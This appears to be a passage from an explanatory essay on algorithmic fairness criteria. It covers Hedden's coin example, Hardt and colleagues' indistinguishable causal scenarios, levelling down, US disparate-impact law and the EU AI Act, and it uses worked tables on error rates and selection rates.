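Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a predictor that is obviously fair and then checks which criteria it violates. In the example, each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor predicts heads if the labeled chance is above 50%, regardless of room. No other method could do better on average.

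The first room has 12 people with coins that land heads 75% of the time and 8 with coins that do so 12.5% of the time. The second has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error | 20% | 40% |
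| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 31.25% | 48% |

The predictor violates equalized odds, demographic parity, predictive parity and both balance conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, it meets only calibration within groups. The base rates are equal, so they can't explain the failures. The predictor makes more mistakes in the second room because the coins there are closer to fair, which makes their results harder to predict.

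If the example works, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Hedden doesn't claim that coins and rooms are like defendants and races, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because one clear case of a fair predictor violating a criterion shows that fairness doesn't always require that criterion.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example concerns the wrong kind of prediction. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a credit or risk score usually applies to one person what a developer has learned from other, similar people. They argue that this difference is morally important, and that a criterion might be necessary for predictions based on groups even if it is unnecessary for predictions based only on an individual's own data.

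Hedden partly anticipates this reply. Suppose an ordinary risk score gives accurate probabilities, and we randomly assign the people it scores to two rooms. Its error rates may differ between the rooms, but the score isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This version weakens the reply because the score uses information from similar people. But a person's room, unlike their race or sex, is still unrelated to everything else in their life.

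Another possible reply is that a coin flip is a poor model of a true outcome. Before the flip, two people whose coins each have a 75% chance of heads do not differ, even if one coin will land heads and the other tails. Honest people and fraudsters, however, already differ before the agency makes its prediction. If we classified people by whether their coins favored heads instead of by how they landed, the predictor would be right about everyone and would satisfy equalized odds. This reply is most convincing when the outcome is already settled, as with past fraud, and less convincing for predictions of future crime.

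The case for keeping calibration as the only statistical requirement is also open to question. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that in ordinary hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias, and asks why algorithms should be different. Hedden's example shows only that calibration passes this particular test, not that it is necessary.

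Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, treats the measures as evidence rather than as definitions of fairness. Violating a criterion can be evidence of bias, and meeting one can be evidence of fairness, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else is known. Hedden also allows that violations may be evidence. In the fraud example, a 20-point FPR gap would be stronger evidence of unfair treatment if the groups had similar distributions of risk, or if an auditor found that the agency had left out records that would have cleared many people in A. It would be weaker evidence if independent checks showed that people just above the threshold had the same probability of fraud in both groups. This seems the most defensible use of error rates, though it requires more investigation than calculating a single number.

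### Two causes with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues proved that some of this investigation is unavoidable. They constructed two scenarios that call for different judgments but produce identical data on scores, outcomes and groups. In both, loan applicants are split evenly between two groups, and 88% of the first group and 12% of the second would repay.

In the first scenario, the lender has a financial record for each applicant. Among people who would repay, the records have the same distribution in both groups, and the same is true among people who would default. A score based only on the record therefore satisfies equalized odds. But the lender can predict better by adding 1 point for members of the first group and subtracting 1 for members of the second. This looks like profiling, whether the lender uses group membership directly or a stand-in such as the language an applicant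 speaks at home.

In the second scenario, the lender scores people only by their wealth, which fully determines their chance of repaying, whatever their group. The first group is richer on average, so the score violates equalized odds even though it doesn't use group membership.

For a score of s, the probability of repayment in both scenarios is

1 / (1 + e^(−2s)).

Here are two applicants who would look the same to an auditor in either scenario:

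| | Applicant in the first group | Applicant in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| How the score arises in the first scenario | Record of 0.5, plus 1 | Record of 0.5, minus 1 |
| How the score arises in the second scenario | Wealth of 1.5 | Wealth of −0.5 |
| Score | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability of repaying | 95% | 27% |
| Score corrected for equalized odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction subtracts 1 from every score in the first group and adds 1 to every score in the second. In the first scenario, this removes the adjustment for group membership and leaves only the financial record. In the second scenario, it introduces one, so two people with very different wealth get the same score. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination."

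No test that uses only scores, outcomes and groups can distinguish the two scenarios. Calibration can't, for example, because the original score is calibrated in both. Adding data on the features doesn't help much, because a single dataset could contain all of them, with wealth equal to the financial record plus the group adjustment. An investigator has to know what the features mean and what causes what.

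Even then, the second scenario may be unfair. If past discrimination made one group poorer, a score based on wealth passes the effects of that discrimination on to today's applicants. Hellman takes unequal error rates seriously for this reason and because the data may be biased. A gap should prompt people to examine why the base rates differ and whether using them would compound an earlier injustice. Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, which may need data on race to interpret other information correctly. For example, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

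### Levelling down

Another objection is that an organization can close a gap in error rates by making some people worse off without making anyone better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have argued that many methods in fair machine learning do this because they are designed to make groups equal, regardless of how well each group fares.

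Post-processing the fraud agency's flags comes close to pure levelling down, because its effects on honest people are very lopsided:

| | Honest members of A inspected | Honest members of B inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 150 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| After post-processing | 143 of 500 | 229 of 800 |

For each honest person in A who avoids an inspection, the agency inspects about 21 more honest people in B. It catches about 12 more fraudsters in B but 19 fewer in A, so it catches less fraud overall. It is hard to see how this helps the honest members of A, who complained that the agency inspected them too often.

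If the agency requires only equal FPRs, the most accurate solution leaves every decision in A unchanged and raises B's FPR to 30%. This is complete levelling down, because honest people in B now face the same risk as honest people in A, and nobody in A is better off.

Someone who values equality for its own sake might still see something good in this, because the groups now share the burden of the agency's ignorance. The argument from incentives is a more practical defense. A policy that makes poor information about A a problem for the agency could lead it to gather better information and eventually make fewer needless inspections in both groups. But this depends on what the agency does next, and honest members of B are worse off immediately.

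The agency could instead cap every group's FPR at, say, 20%. Using its score, it could meet this limit with a threshold of 60 in A and 50 in B. This would spare 50 honest people in A from inspection without inspecting any more people in B, but 50 more fraudsters in A would escape. Accuracy would stay at 80.5%. The FPRs would still differ, at 20% in A and 10% in B, so the agency would fail equalized odds while doing more for honest people than the method that satisfies it.

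When the inputs predict better for one group, the only way to equalize error rates may be to level down, making predictions less accurate for that group, as in the Red and Blue example of Liang and colleagues. Whether equality justifies that loss of accuracy depends on what is being distributed. A small loss of accuracy in deciding who gets a reminder letter is easier to accept than worse medical diagnoses for the group that a test currently serves well.

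### What discrimination law measures

American law generally doesn't treat unequal error rates as discrimination in themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that courts applying the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection look mainly for discriminatory purpose, following the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Washington v. Davis*. An error-rate gap might help show such a purpose, but it can easily arise without one.

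Disparate-impact law, which applies in fields such as employment and housing, forbids practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if the harm is unintended. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well, so the Supreme Court found it illegal whatever the company's motive. A requirement that was necessary for the job would have been lawful despite its unequal effects.

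Employment cases usually begin with selection rates. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a violation of the four-fifths rule as evidence of adverse impact. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress that the rule isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They describe it as a crude test that can flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny.

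Comparing selection rates can lead to very different conclusions from comparing error rates. Suppose we apply the four-fifths rule to the fraud example, treating people who escape inspection as the ones selected:

| Classifier | Not flagged in A | Not flagged in B | Ratio | Equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 78% | 0.58 | No |
| Post-processed using the score | 55% | 70% | 0.79 | Yes |
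| Perfect | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | Yes |

All three fall below 0.8, including a classifier that never makes a mistake. Conversely, the bank in the Dutch mortgage example that selected 30% of each group would pass easily, although its FPRs were 10% and 25.6%.

New York City's Local Law 144 also relies on selection rates. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio." The groups are defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

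One practical reason for this approach is that employers, like lenders, can't observe how the people they reject would have done, so they can count selections but not false negatives.

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's July 2026 lending rule, described earlier, went in the same direction.

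But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue employers on this basis. Some states also have their own disparate-impact laws. At the federal level, the order therefore mainly changes who brings cases, at least in employment.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating error rates but doesn't require them to be equal. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. Their technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is intended to be used on. A provider could report FPRs and FNRs by group to help meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require a particular fairness measure.

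These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Existing European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

### The frontier as evidence of a better alternative

A fairness-accuracy frontier could be most useful at a later stage of an American disparate-impact case. Under Title VII, even after the employer shows that a practice is job-related and necessary for the business, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

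Suppose an employer's model has an accuracy of 79% and selects 50% of men and 30% of women. A search of similar models finds two others:

| Model | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 79% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| First alternative | 80% | 46% | 36% | 0.78 |
| Second alternative | 76% | 42% | 39% | 0.93 |

The first alternative dominates the current model, which is good evidence that the employer could have reduced the disparity without sacrificing accuracy. The second is fairer still but less accurate than the current model. Whether it would serve the employer's needs depends on how much three points of accuracy matter for the job, which the frontier can't show.

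The frontier's axes also have to match the legal question. If the frontier measures error-rate gaps, a model on it might come closer to equalized odds while making selection rates less equal. A worker claiming disparate impact would normally need a frontier that measures the disparity in selection rates.

Some technically available models are not lawful alternatives. The fraud agency can halve its FPR gap with no loss of accuracy by using different thresholds in A and B. An employer couldn't do this with a hiring test, because Title VII separately forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. The relevant frontier contains only models the employer could legally use, such as those that apply the same features and threshold to everyone.

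The evidence is stronger if the worker's expert searched for the alternative model using one set of applicants and compared it with the original using another. Otherwise the alternative may look better only by chance. The employer may also have considerations that accuracy doesn't measure, such as the cost of collecting a new feature or the greater harm of one kind of mistake. If the alternative does as well on those too, the original disparity is much harder to justify.
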